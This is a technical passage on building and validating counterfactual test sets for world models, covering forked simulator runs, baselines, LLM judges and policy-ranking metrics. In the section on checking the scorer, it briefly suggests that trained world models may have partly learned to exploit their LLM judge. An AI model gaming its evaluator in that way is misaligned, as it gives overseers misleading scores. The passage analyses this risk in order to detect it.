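Changing the objective cannot replace data for an action that is entirely missing. A world model cannot learn to predict the effect of a kick without a recording of one, unless something similar in the log or in pretraining carries over. The most valuable recordings are probably of actions that a planner or a partly trained policy would choose, as in *WoVR*, because they test the actions that the model currently overrates.

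Neither remedy solves the problem of hidden orders in Diplomacy. Ni and colleagues increased the training data for Qwen3-1.7B from 20,000 transitions to 320,000. With everyone's orders in the prompt, the share of boards it predicted perfectly rose from 59.7 to 88.4 per cent. But when the other players' orders were hidden, its F1 score on orders never given rose only from 43.9 to 47.1 per cent. The model had learned the rules much better, but it still couldn't know the six other players' secret orders. Ni and colleagues recommend that a planner consider a range of possible orders by the other players instead of a single guess. It should also test every plan against the same imagined opponents, much as *WhatIf* compares plans under the same sampled conditions.

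## How to build a counterfactual test set

To get an answer key, the people who build a test have to carry out the alternative actions and record what happens. The usual method is a matched fork, and the whole procedure has six steps:

1. Decide whether the test asks interventional or counterfactual questions.
2. Save states from runs that the model will not train on.
3. Choose a few alternative actions for each state.
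4. Run each action from its own copy of the state, with the hidden conditions unchanged.
5. Record the full outcome of every run, including failures and runs in which nothing happened.
6. Label how each action is new compared with the training log.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) uses the term "same-world constraint" for the need to replay the same world and change only one decision. Two predicted videos can both look plausible and still violate the constraint if the background conditions differ between them.

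### What each item asks

Interventional and counterfactual items need different inputs and different reference answers. For an interventional item, the model gets the history and an action, and the answer is how often each outcome occurs over many runs with different hidden conditions. For a counterfactual item, the model also gets the outcome of the original action, and the answer is the outcome of a single fork.

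Mixing the two makes a test unfair. At the either-or door, scoring history-only predictions against single forks would give even a perfect model an error rate of 50 per cent.

Interventional questions usually take more runs to answer than counterfactual ones. If a push opens a door half the time, 100 runs estimate that rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and it takes 400 runs to halve the error. When nothing is hidden or random, one run is enough to answer both kinds of question, so starting with a text game that has fixed rules takes the least compute.

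### Saving a state and returning to it

*Two Actions from One State* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how to collect forks. Their program restores a logged simulator state and runs the logged action, then restores the same state and runs a different action. They used most of their forks to train a JEPA, but the same steps work for building a test set.

A full restoration covers positions, velocities, object poses, goals, contacts, end-of-episode flags and the internal state of the robot's controller. If any of these is left out, the resulting difference can look like an effect of the action. Suppose a boat was moving at 2 metres per second when its state was saved, and the program restores its position but not its speed in one of two forks. After a second, the boat's positions in the two forks will differ by up to 2 metres for reasons unrelated to its heading.

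A simple check on a restored state is to rerun the logged action from it and compare the result with the original recording. *Two Actions from One State* reports this check for 200 states of Reacher, a simulated robot arm. Joint positions and velocities matched to within 10⁻¹⁵, and the image error was 0.0199, just under the limit of 0.02. The restored state included the arm's target, which an ordinary reset would have moved to a random place.

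Inexact restoration harms a test more than it harms training. In one experiment, the starting states of the two forks differed by up to 8.7 times the typical effect of an action. Models trained on these forks had planning success rates within 7 points of those of models trained on exactly restored forks. But in the worst case, the error in their predicted action effects rose from 0.22 to 6.66. A test set built from such forks would give the wrong size or even the wrong direction for many effects.

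The program records the action that the simulator carried out, which can differ from the requested action because the simulator limits commands to the allowed range. It also discards a pair of forks if either run ends the episode. That may be harmless in training, but a test set should keep these pairs, because crashes and dropped objects often end an episode and are among the outcomes a planner most needs to predict.

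### What different environments can hold fixed

| Source of answers | Can hold fixed | Cannot fully hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Text game with fixed rules | The whole state, including hidden objects | Nothing, if the save includes any random numbers |
| Software sandbox | Files, databases and installed programs | Live websites, outside services and exact timing |
| Simulator with a fixed random seed | The starting state and the sequence of random numbers | What each number is used for after the actions diverge |
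| Real robot, reset between runs | The rough positions of the robot and objects | Exact contacts, friction, wear and sensor noise |

In a text game, a builder can copy the saved state or replay the same commands from the start. In a software sandbox, the builder can snapshot the virtual machine, freeze the clock and replay recorded replies from outside services. Replaying replies fails when the alternative action requests something that nobody recorded, such as a different web page.

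Fixing a simulator's random seed gives every run the same sequence of random numbers, but an action can still change unrelated events. Suppose a game uses the next random number to move a guard on each turn, and a kick also uses one to decide the damage. After a kick, the guard's move uses a different number, so the guard may walk into another room even though the kick had nothing to do with the guard. Using separate sequences for the guard and the damage prevents this.

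A less obvious problem is that the same odds can come from different mechanisms. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train counterfactual world models on pairs of runs that share their randomness, and note that several causal models can fit the same environment. Any of these models will do for their purpose, which is to reduce noise in reinforcement learning, but the choice matters for an answer key. A programmer could use one random number to build either the all-or-nothing door or the either-or door, and the same seed would give opposite counterfactual answers. A seeded fork gives a sound counterfactual answer only if the random number represents something definite in the simulated world, such as the condition of the lock. Otherwise it is better to run many seeds and ask the interventional question.

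Testing on real robots removes the doubt about whether a simulator is realistic, but nobody can restore a robot's surroundings exactly between trials. *Kairos* (2026), a technical report on a world model for robots, proposes a test in which the model predicts the results of several actions from one state, and the robot then performs each action from "matched or carefully reset" states. Its examples include grasping or pushing an object, lifting or sliding it, moving quickly or slowly, and stopping or continuing when contact is unstable. The proposed scores include contact and success under each action, and whether the model ranks the actions in the right order. *Kairos* describes the test as future work and reports no results from it.

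Because the resets are approximate, such a test needs repeated runs. If a block's final position has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre when the robot repeats the same push, a single run of each of two pushes measures the difference between them with a standard error of about 1.4 centimetres. Ten runs of each push reduce this to about 0.45 centimetres. This gives a good estimate of the average difference, which answers the interventional question. It doesn't show what a different push would have done on one particular attempt, because the exact contact and friction of that attempt can't be reproduced.

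### A worked example from driving

Zhang and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to test whether world models can show what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had moved differently. They began with 72 placements, each a starting arrangement of the camera car and one other vehicle. In 26 placements the other vehicle pulls out of a side street, in 19 it cuts in ahead of the camera car, and in 27 it is already ahead and brakes.

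The alternative actions change only how fast the camera car travels along its original path. It moves at 1.6 times its original speed, slows to 0.4 times or stops completely. Every placement has an accelerating version, and most also have the other two, which gives 186 cases. Each case consists of three runs:

- In the factual run, the car drives as it originally did and the event happens.
- In the counterfactual run, the car takes the alternative action and the event still happens. This is the right answer.
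- In the null run, the car takes the alternative action but the event does not happen during the recording.

Each run has 25 frames, recorded at ten frames per second. The first 15 are the shared history, and the model has to predict the last ten. A prediction could resemble the right answer just by showing the right street from the right position, so the test set includes a null run to check for this. The camera moves identically in the counterfactual and null runs, so the event is the only important difference between them.

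The score uses an image encoder to measure the average similarity s between the frames of two videos. A video's preference for the counterfactual run over the null run is

Δ(video) = s(video, counterfactual) − s(video, null)

and the recovered fraction places this preference on a scale from the null run to the counterfactual run:

recovered fraction = [Δ(prediction) − Δ(null)] / [Δ(counterfactual) − Δ(null)]

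Suppose the counterfactual and null runs have a similarity of 0.90. Any video has a similarity of 1 with itself, so Δ is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 for the counterfactual run and 0.90 − 1 = −0.10 for the null run. If a prediction has a similarity of 0.84 with the counterfactual run and 0.88 with the null run, its Δ is −0.04, and its recovered fraction is (−0.04 + 0.10) / 0.20 = 0.30.

A score of 0 means the prediction matches the null run, and 1 means it matches the right answer. Any video equally similar to both runs scores 0.5, possibly including one too blurred to show whether the event happened, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the model recovered half of the event. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured the perceptual distance between each prediction and the right answer, which is lower for a better match.

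The models tested were Vista and DrivingWorld, which generates video token by token. For a direct prediction, the model received the history and the car's new movement. A second method also used the factual continuation, the ten frames that followed in the factual run. It estimated how far away everything in those frames was, converted the pixels into coloured points in space and redrew them from the camera's new position. The world model, without further training, filled in whatever the recording did not show. The table gives the recovered fractions.

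| Event | Cases | Vista, direct | Vista, with continuation | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | 60 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Cutting in | 45 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Braking ahead | 81 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All | 186 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Overall, the direct predictions were more like the run without the event. Using the continuation also cut the perceptual distance from 0.423 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.291 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld.

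Redrawing the recorded pixels accounts for nearly all of the improvement in recovered fraction. With only that step added to the direct predictions, Vista scored 0.68 overall and DrivingWorld scored 0.67. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that direct prediction leaves out information needed for the answer, but it does not show that either world model can infer hidden conditions from an outcome.

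Another control shows why the second measure was necessary. Zhang and colleagues replaced the evidence with a frame from a different case with the same type of event and change of speed. The recovered fraction hardly fell, from 0.66 to 0.62 for Vista and from 0.67 to 0.64 for DrivingWorld. The perceptual distance more than doubled for both, because the predictions showed the correct type of event but in a different scene.

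The braking cases are a control for another confound, in which the new action's effect looks like the event. The vehicle ahead is already visible in the history, and when the camera car accelerates, that vehicle looks larger whether or not it brakes. A model can therefore generate something like the event without any information that it happened. Using the continuation raised Vista's score by only 0.09 in these cases, compared with 0.46 in the side-street cases. The most informative events can't be predicted from the history and don't look like an effect of the new action.

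In all 186 cases, the other vehicle is visible in at least two frames of the factual run, as the builders required. A later image check flagged 19 cases, many of which differed only faintly between the counterfactual and null runs, but excluding them did not change the comparison. The scores were also stable when the models regenerated their predictions with new random seeds. However, cases from the same placement share the same event, so the benchmark has closer to 72 independent examples than 186.

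The answer key relies on scripted traffic, which limits how far ahead it is accurate. The other vehicle follows its script whatever the camera car does. This is reasonable for a one-second prediction, since human drivers take about a second to react, but over a longer period the answers would be wrong. For example, a scripted pedestrian would keep walking when a real one would have stopped because the car slowed down, and a model that correctly predicted the stop would be marked wrong. The alternative actions are also ordinary ones that affect little except the camera's position. The benchmark therefore tests counterfactual prediction for familiar actions, and a test of unseen actions would need unfamiliar ones.

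### Five kinds of branch

Builders also need to record what changed between two runs. *CG-World* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides useful labels for this. Its dataset comes from the project files of computer-graphics productions, and part of it shows several versions of scenes in which containers are handled on a desktop. The table applies the paper's five kinds of branch to the door with a hidden lock.

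| Kind of branch | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual trajectory | Nothing | A visitor turns the key on Tuesday and the door opens |
| Observational intervention | The view, but not the events | The same visit from a camera on the ceiling |
| Action intervention | The action, from a fixed starting state | From the same starting state, a visitor pushes |
| Mechanism intervention | A physical property or rule | A visitor turns the key, but the hinges are rusty |
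| Strict counterfactual | An action, state or mechanism in one recorded event | Tuesday's visit again, with the lock in the same condition, but the visitor pushes |

A branch counts as a strict counterfactual only if it starts from a fully recorded factual run, keeps the hidden conditions of that run, carries out the alternative, and records the effect on that individual event. The counterfactual runs in CARLA meet all four criteria. Resetting a robot by hand does not keep the hidden conditions, and a world model that generates a video of the alternative does not carry it out.

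The desktop subset has 1,000 families of branches, each built around one factual run. It includes 100,000 observational branches, which show the same events under different cameras, lighting or image quality, but only 5,000 strict counterfactuals that change an action. A further 5,000 change a mechanism, such as friction or the level of liquid in a container. The dataset can therefore test far fewer different actions than its total number of branches suggests. The action branches vary the grasp, speed, tilt, path and moment of release, and labels mark failures such as spills and slips.

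*CG-World* warns against treating its records as physical ground truth, because production files can contain stylised or corrected motion. Its three experiments cover video generation, action prediction and robot control. None scores a world model on the counterfactual branches, so it is not yet clear how hard those branches are to predict.

### Finding actions that are unseen but possible

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) draws its alternative actions from random sampling, a policy's proposals, a planner's candidates or a store of past actions. Random sampling is the easiest method and often the least informative. A text game with 20 verbs and 30 objects has 600 two-word commands. If only 30 of them do anything in a given room, a model that always answers "nothing changes" scores 95 per cent on random items.

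Random motor commands can be just as uninformative if their effects are too small to see, as they often were in Subramanian's simulator. *Two Actions from One State* ran each action for five steps, and at most 1.2 per cent of its pairs had nearly the same physical outcome. The simulators and measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but running an action for longer is a simple way to make its effect visible.

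A policy or planner proposes actions that are more likely to have an effect. A planner also proposes actions that the model overrates. But many of these actions may have appeared in training, so a test of unseen actions also needs a way to find new actions that are possible.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, offer one. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, tests robot policies, not world models, and "counterfactual" in its name refers to an alternative instruction. It keeps the familiar scenes of an existing benchmark and assigns a new task that the scene allows, such as picking up an object that was only part of the background during training. There are 50 tasks:

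- 15 involve former background objects.
- 10 involve different target objects.
- 10 are longer tasks with new targets.
- 15 involve objects absent from the robot training in these scenes.

For each run, Fang and colleagues recorded whether the robot did the new task and whether it did the old one instead. The policy π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2 per cent of runs and the old task in 60.9 per cent. In one group of tasks, removing the old task's object raised three policies' average success rate on the new task from 20 to 40 per cent. Some of their failures were therefore due to habit rather than lack of skill.

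A test for world models can use the same idea by storing the outcome of the usual action beside the right answer. If a model predicts that a kick will do exactly what a push would have done, the builder can then count the error as a habitual answer.

Labelling each test action by how it is new allows each kind to be scored separately. The labels can follow the four kinds of unseen action: an unlogged pairing, a new combination, a value outside the logged range, or a new type. For continuous movements, the direction matters too. In one experiment in *Two Actions from One State*, the training forks varied the action only in certain directions. The model's predictions explained 64 per cent of the variation in the action's effect in those directions and 10 per cent in the others. With forks in every direction, the figure was about 68 per cent for both groups. A single score for the restricted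 model would have hidden how poorly it predicted effects in the directions left out.

### Keeping forks from one state together

All the forks from one state should go on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise a model can learn about a test item from training forks that share its objects, layout and hidden conditions. For example, if the key and push forks from one either-or door are separated, the training fork may reveal the condition of the lock in the test fork.

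If items are split at random, a test item will almost certainly have a sibling, another fork from the same state, in the training data. With four forks per state and a fifth of all items in the test set, the chance that at least one of a test item's three siblings is in the training data is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent. Assigning whole states to one side of the split prevents this, but assigning whole episodes is better because two states a second apart can be almost identical. *CG-World* also keeps different versions of a production on the same side, and does the same for scenes that share assets.

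LIBERO-CF reuses its training scenes to test whether a policy can do something new in a familiar place. A world-model test can also reuse training scenes. The training data may then include ordinary logged transitions from those scenes, but it must exclude the test forks and any other record of the new action.

### A text game with one verb held out

The following design applies these steps to a language world model. The game lists every object and its properties, has fixed rules and uses no random numbers, so one run is enough to answer each question. Its verbs include "push" and "kick", but training leaves out "kick". Pushing or kicking a loose object moves it into the next room. Both actions open a wooden door, but kicking also splits the frame. Neither action affects an iron door or an object bolted to the floor.

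Holding out the verb "kick" means removing every transition in which anyone kicks something, including failed attempts and synonyms such as "boot", along with any help text that explains the command. Even a few leaked examples could matter. When Fang and colleagues trained a real robot's policy with no demonstrations of four new tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. It succeeded in 8 with one demonstration per task and in 22 with two.

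The builders then save 100 states from 100 separate playthroughs, on maps that do not appear in training, and run four actions from each.

| Action | How it is new | Result if something changes | Items with a change | Items without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the crate | Familiar verb and object, logged together | The crate moves to the next room | 75 | 25 |
| Push the statue | Familiar verb and object, never logged together | The statue moves to the next room | 75 | 25 |
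| Kick the crate | New verb with a familiar effect | The crate moves to the next room | 75 | 25 |
| Kick the door | New verb with a new effect | The door opens and its frame splits | 75 | 25 |

This gives 400 items. The builders choose the states so that each action has no effect in 25 of its 100 items, so a model that always predicts "nothing changes" scores 25 per cent. They also run "push the door" from every state and store the result as the habitual answer to "kick the door". A model that predicts pushes correctly and gives the same answer for every kick would score 100 per cent on the first three actions and 25 per cent on the last.

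Comparing the four scores separates the sources of difficulty. Pushing and kicking the crate have the same result, so a lower score for the kick is due to the unfamiliar verb. A further drop for kicking the door is due to the new effect. A low score for pushing the statue would mean that the model does poorly even on new pairings of familiar words.

Each item should appear in two versions, one that states the rule for kicking and one that doesn't. Only the version with the rule gives the model enough information to infer that the frame splits, so a failure on the other version isn't evidence of poor generalisation. The builders can also replace "kick" with an invented word, which the model can't have met in pretraining. Either way, they should test the base model alongside copies trained on the same log by SFT and by RLVR.

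This is a small test. If a model gets half of the 75 changed items for one action right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Adding states would improve precision more than adding actions per state, because forks from one state have much in common. The result would also cover only one held-out verb, "kick". Repeating the training with "pull" or "burn" held out instead would show whether "kick" is typical.

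Nothing in the game is hidden yet, so the test does not separate interventional from counterfactual questions. A variant could give each door hinges that are loose in half of the states and firm in the rest, and leave the hinges out of the state description. A kick opens the door only if the hinges are loose. A push never opens it, but makes a door with loose hinges rattle. The prompt explains these rules, and the model predicts the result of the kick twice, first from the history alone and then from the history plus the result of a push. The best possible accuracy is 50 per cent for the first prediction and 100 per cent for the second. If a model's accuracy does not rise, it is not using the push as evidence about the hinges, even if it estimates accurately how often kicks succeed.

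## How to check that a counterfactual test set measures what it should

A test set with a correct answer key can still give misleading scores. Repeated runs of the simulator may differ, the alternative action may change nothing the model can observe, or a predictor that ignores actions may score well. Each of these problems needs a separate check.

| Check | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Run the same action twice | Random variation that looks like an effect of the action |
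| Compare what the model can observe after each action | Items that no model could answer |
| Score trivial predictors | High scores that need no knowledge of actions |
| Search the training data for each test action | Familiar actions labelled as new |
| Give the scorer predictions of known quality | A scorer that rewards style or misses errors |
| Compare scores with real outcomes | Scores unrelated to good decisions |
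| Resample whole states | Error bars that are too narrow |

### Running the same action twice

Rerunning an action from a restored state also measures the noise floor, which is how much the outcome varies when the action stays the same. If the outcomes of two different actions differ by a similar amount, the difference may be due to noise alone.

Subramanian reran all 2,000 episodes on the original type of set-up, and all 393 million recorded image values matched. A Linux computer given the same actions did not reproduce the images exactly, although the trained models' average errors matched to four digits. Even tiny differences could matter in that simulator because many actions move the particles by less than a thousandth of a pixel. All forks from one state should therefore run on the same machine with the same software.

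The repeat also shows how high a score can reasonably go. Suppose two real runs of the same terminal commands give identical output only 90 per cent of the time, because some outputs contain timestamps or random numbers. A perfect simulator would also score about 90 per cent under exact match, so a model that scores 88 per cent has little left to gain. A model that always gives the most common output could score above 90 per cent, though it would be a worse simulator.

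### Whether the model can observe the effect

An alternative action can change the simulator's state without changing the model's input. This happened in 41.5 per cent of Subramanian's one-step forks. When the alternative was the average training action rather than a command from another episode, 58 per cent of the image pairs were identical. With commands from other episodes, about a third of the pairs were still identical after both three and five steps.

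Some identical pairs are valid test items. If a visitor kicks an iron door and nothing in the simulator changes, "nothing happens" is the right answer, and a model should predict it. If the kick loosens a hidden bolt, the two observations also match, but they can't show whether a model predicts the change to the bolt. A builder with access to the simulator's full state can tell these cases apart and keep the first kind.

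A related check is whether the model's input contains enough information to answer the question. Subramanian's soft objects had one of three levels of stiffness, and simple classifiers were tested on identifying the level. They were right 33.0 to 33.5 per cent of the time from full-resolution images, which is no better than guessing. Even with the exact motion of the particles, they were right only 28.5 to 39.5 per cent of the time. A classifier given the material's parameters directly scored 100 per cent, so the classifier worked. The forces were too weak and brief to reveal the stiffness, so failing this question would not have shown a flaw in a world model.

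### Predictors that know nothing about actions

Three trivial predictors are worth scoring on every test set. One copies the last state, one ignores the action, and one predicts the average outcome.

Suppose a test has 1,000 forks, and the action leaves the state unchanged in 800 of them. The table compares copying the current state with a useful model and a model that always predicts some change.

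| Predictor | Right on 800 unchanged forks | Right on 200 changed forks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last state | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Useful model | 680 | 100 | 78% |
| Always predicts a change | 0 | 120 | 12% |

Copying has higher overall accuracy than the useful model. Scoring only the changed forks corrects this ranking, because copying gets 0 per cent and the useful model gets 50. But the model that always predicts a change gets 60 per cent on those forks, so the builder also needs to report how often each model predicts a change that didn't happen. The useful model does this in at most 15 per cent of the unchanged forks, while the model that always predicts a change does it in all of them.

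The same problem arises within a single state. If a room has 20 properties and a kick changes one, copying gets 95 per cent of the properties right. An F1 score avoids this by counting only changes:

F1 = 2 × correctly predicted changes / (predicted changes + real changes)

If a kick opens the door and splits its frame, but the model predicts that the door opens and a crate moves, the model's F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A model that copies the state from before the kick scores zero because it predicts no changes.

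A test set should count something as changed if it differs between the forks, not if it differs from the starting state. A crate already sliding down a ramp will keep sliding whether the visitor kicks the door or pushes it, so predicting the slide shows no knowledge of either action. *Twin Rollouts* (2026), which studies interactive video models, forks a simulator to get masks of the parts of each frame that the changed action affects. A scorer can then check separately whether the right things differ inside the mask and whether everything outside it matches between the forks.

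The builder can calculate the best possible score for a predictor that ignores the action, with no need to train one. Suppose four actions from a state lead to outcomes A, A, B and C. The best such predictor always answers A for that state and scores 50 per cent. If most states in a test are like this, 55 per cent accuracy is very weak evidence that a model uses the action.

Predicting the average is hardest to beat when the score is squared error. Suppose a push moves a block 4 centimetres half of the time and misses it otherwise. A prediction of 2 centimetres is never right, but its squared error is always 4. A model that picks one of the two real outcomes at random has a squared error of 0 half of the time and 16 otherwise, which averages 8. Interventional items are better scored by comparing the predicted frequency of each outcome with the real frequency. On counterfactual items, a model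 that is also given the original outcome should beat the average. If it doesn't, it has learned nothing from that outcome.

Comparing accuracy with random guessing can also mislead when some answers are more common than others. Subramanian tested whether the models' predictions revealed which quarter of the image the actuator was pushing in. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and the main models' predictions gave 38 to 40 per cent accuracy. However, always naming the quarter that was most common in training gave 40.1 per cent.

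### Whether the actions are new

A text search for "kick" will miss synonyms, abbreviations and scripts that call the same command. It is safer to convert every logged action to a standard form, such as verb, object and settings, and search those forms. To check that an action was never logged in a particular state, the search has to cover the state as well. For robot movements, the builder can find the closest logged movement made in a similar state and report how far it is from the test movement.

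Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* how much a small overlap between test items and recorded data can matter. Their system, Trace2Env, simulates an environment with a language model that consults a reference file compiled from recorded sessions. The file raised the average score on 354 terminal predictions by 5.4 points out of 100. The gain was 17.9 points on the 42 predictions whose task also appeared in the recorded sessions and 3.7 points on the other 312, so about 12 per cent of the items supplied two-fifths of the gain. With a different language model, the gain on the 312 items was only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The overlap here was between tasks, but scoring familiar and new actions separately would reveal the same kind of inflation.

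When the pretraining data are closed, only the developer can run such a search. One solution is to test the model on facts that can't have been in the data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes about 1,000 fictional worlds for training search agents, each built around a database of 300 to 500 invented rows, such as a ranking of smartphones sold in 2029. Automated searches check that the invented facts don't appear online. The aim was to stop agents from answering from memory, and a test set can use fictional worlds for the same reason.

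An easier check is to reverse a familiar rule. If the prompt says that kicking a wooden door locks it, a model that relies on memory will predict that the door opens. The drop in accuracy from the ordinary rule to the reversed one roughly measures that reliance, although some of the drop may come from trouble following unusual instructions. Another check is to remove the rule and the description of the state from the prompt. Any accuracy above that of the trivial predictors must then come from memory or from clues in the wording.

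None of this proves that an action was absent from pretraining, so a careful label would be "absent from the world-model log, pretraining unknown". This uncertainty matters less for measuring what RLVR adds, because the base and trained models share the same pretraining. But RLVR may still improve the score by making a memorised answer more likely.

### Checking the scorer

A language model that acts as judge needs much more checking than an exact-match program, which needs little. AgentWorldBench, the benchmark that accompanies *Qwen-AgentWorld*, uses such a judge and has 2,170 items in seven domains, including terminals, web search and Android phones. Five frontier models worked on tasks from nine existing benchmarks, and in each item a world model must predict what the real environment returned after one of their actions. For text domains, the builders took the first turn, the last turn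 and three in between from each session, then kept a random half of all the items.

The judge sees the real observation beside the predicted one and gives each of five dimensions a mark from 1 to 5:

- format: whether the output follows the environment's conventions
- factuality: whether the stated facts are correct
- consistency: whether the output fits with earlier turns
- realism: whether it behaves like the real environment
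- quality: whether it is complete without being too long

The benchmark's score is the average, rescaled to 0–100. The judge's instructions also set different standards for different content. As in the model's training, deterministic content must match exactly. Content that was already in the environment, such as the version of an installed program, only has to be plausible unless the session has already revealed it. Timestamps and process numbers only have to be in the right format and within a sensible range.

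To calibrate the judge, the researchers showed it two observations in random order, one real and one from a world model, and asked which was real. They revised its instructions until its accuracy was stable. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 then each scored all the world models. Gemini was the most lenient and GPT-5.2 the strictest, but they ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 between pairs of judges (1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship). The researchers chose GPT-5.2 because it was the best at recognising real observations.

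Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a bias. If all three prefer tidy, complete-looking output, they will agree on a ranking that rewards tidiness. Judges can also agree fairly easily on the order of models that range from poor to good, so this agreement is weak evidence that they mark single predictions correctly. The real-or-simulated test has a similar weakness, since a judge may recognise a language model's style without noticing factual errors.

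The rule-based checks in *Qwen-AgentWorld* offer a comparison that depends less on the judge. Across the 15 models with both scores, the rank correlation between the judge's averages and the rule-based averages is about 0.76. The project's own larger model drops from first under the judge to fourth under the rules, and its smaller one drops from fourth to twelfth. Some disagreement is natural because the rules cover a narrower set of abilities. But both models were trained mainly to score well on the same five dimensions the judge uses, and we would expect such drops if they had partly learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

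A more direct check is to give the judge predictions of known quality. The builder takes real observations, changes one important fact in some of them, and rewords others without changing their meaning. A good judge marks down the first group and not the second. Suppose the judge accepts 95 per cent of correct predictions and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right with probability p, the judge will accept a share

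m = 0.95p + 0.20(1 − p)

A model that is right 40 per cent of the time scores 50 per cent, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time scores 65. The judge therefore shrinks a 20-point difference to 15. If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both models, each model's true accuracy p can be recovered from its score m as p = (m − 0.20) / 0.75. The rates will differ if one model has learned to exploit the judge, so the builder should also have people mark a sample of each model's real predictions.

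Even with a perfect judge, AgentWorldBench would not test counterfactuals. Each item uses an action that an agent actually took, with no second action from the same state for comparison. Capable agents tend to choose sensible actions, so a model can often do well by predicting what usually happens next. The benchmark is separated from the training data by source rather than by action, so its commands may all be familiar to the model. Some of the rule-based checks use contrasting pairs, but they keep the action fixed and vary the hidden state.

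In *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots, embodied agents and world models, and found that hardly any measure counterfactual ability. All 34 benchmarks in their world-model category score predictions without carrying out an action, and only four of the 160 turn predictions into actions and score the result.

### Whether a better score leads to better decisions

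An agent that succeeds inside a world model may fail in the real environment. In one of Long and colleagues' experiments, an agent completed 97 per cent of ALFWorld tasks inside a language model prompted to simulate the game. When they replayed its actions in the real game, only 3 per cent succeeded. With Trace2Env, the agent completed 88 per cent of tasks in simulation and 85 per cent on replay. In one example, the agent typed "put", a command the game doesn't support. The prompted model showed the object in its new place, so the agent carried on from a state the real game never reached.

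Forks allow a direct check for single actions because the answer key contains the outcome of every candidate. The builder takes the action that the model predicts will do best and looks up its actual outcome. Suppose three actions succeed 90, 70 and 20 per cent of the time. A random choice succeeds 60 per cent of the time on average. If the model picks the second action, it gains 10 points over random choice, out of a possible 30.

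Some predictions matter much more than others. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed*, tested language world models in 31 environments by using them to check, propose and plan actions. Performance depended mostly on a few key steps and much less on the length of the task. Suppose a task has 18 easy steps and 2 key ones, and a plan works only if the model predicts all 20 correctly. A model with 99 per cent accuracy on easy steps and 50 per cent on key steps averages 94.1 per cent and gets the whole task right 21 per cent of the time. A model with 95 per cent accuracy on easy steps and 90 per cent on key steps has almost the same average, 94.5 per cent, but gets the whole task right 32 per cent of the time.

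To check whether a world model can compare whole policies, researchers run several policies in reality and inside the model. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the two rankings are. With n policies and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n(n² − 1)]

This treats all ranking errors alike, even though swapping two almost equally good policies matters little. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024) therefore introduced Mean Maximum Rank Violation (MMRV). For each policy, MMRV finds the largest real difference in success rate between that policy and any other that the model ranks on the wrong side of it. It then averages these differences over all policies, so lower is better.

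Suppose four policies have real success rates of 80, 60, 55 and 20 per cent, and three world models predict these rates:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | ρ | MMRV | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 80 | 60 | 55 | 20 | | | |
| Model 1 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 8.75 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 50 | 15 | 45 | 0.8 | 0.175 | 21.25 |
| Model 3 | 40 | 30 | 28 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 26.75 |

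Model 1 swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by 5 points, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0) / 4 = 0.025. Model 2 swaps C and D, which differ by 35 points, so its MMRV is seven times as high, although both models have the same rank correlation. Model 3 has perfect scores on both measures, even though the success rates it predicts are only about half the real ones. It would be useful for choosing the best policy, but not for judging whether any policy is reliable enough to use.

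Published systems also show that a model can rank policies well and still mispredict their success rates. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that a video model ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. In *ProWorld* (2026), a video model tested on 12 pairs of policy and task predicted rates that were too high. Adding failed attempts to its training data raised the Pearson correlation with real success only from 0.93 to 0.95, but according to the fitted lines, the predicted success of a policy that really succeeds 10 per cent of the time fell from 26 to 19 per cent. Two other video models had correlations of 0.67 and 0.33 on the same pairs.

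Four policies are enough to explain the measures but not to validate a world model. Four of the 24 possible orders give a rank correlation of at least 0.8, so a random ranking does that well one time in six. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, has four methods per task and pools 16 method-task pairs to get steadier figures. However, a model that only predicts which tasks are easy can achieve a high pooled correlation without ranking the methods correctly within any task.

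*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) addresses a similar confound. Training on more episodes can both lower a robot policy's error on recorded data and raise its real success rate, so the two can correlate even if the error adds no information beyond the number of episodes. The paper therefore subtracts from each quantity its average among policies trained on the same number of episodes, then recomputes the correlation. For world models, subtracting each task's average would show whether a score can distinguish policies on the same task.

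Accuracy on logged data can be a poor substitute for these tests. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, ranking six robot policies by their error on recorded demonstrations gave an average MMRV of 0.375 over three groups of tasks, where a lower value means closer agreement with the real-world ranking. Running the policies in a carefully matched physics simulator gave 0.056. The policies were predicting actions rather than their consequences, but a test set of logged transitions carries a similar risk.

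### Good-looking video and successful robots

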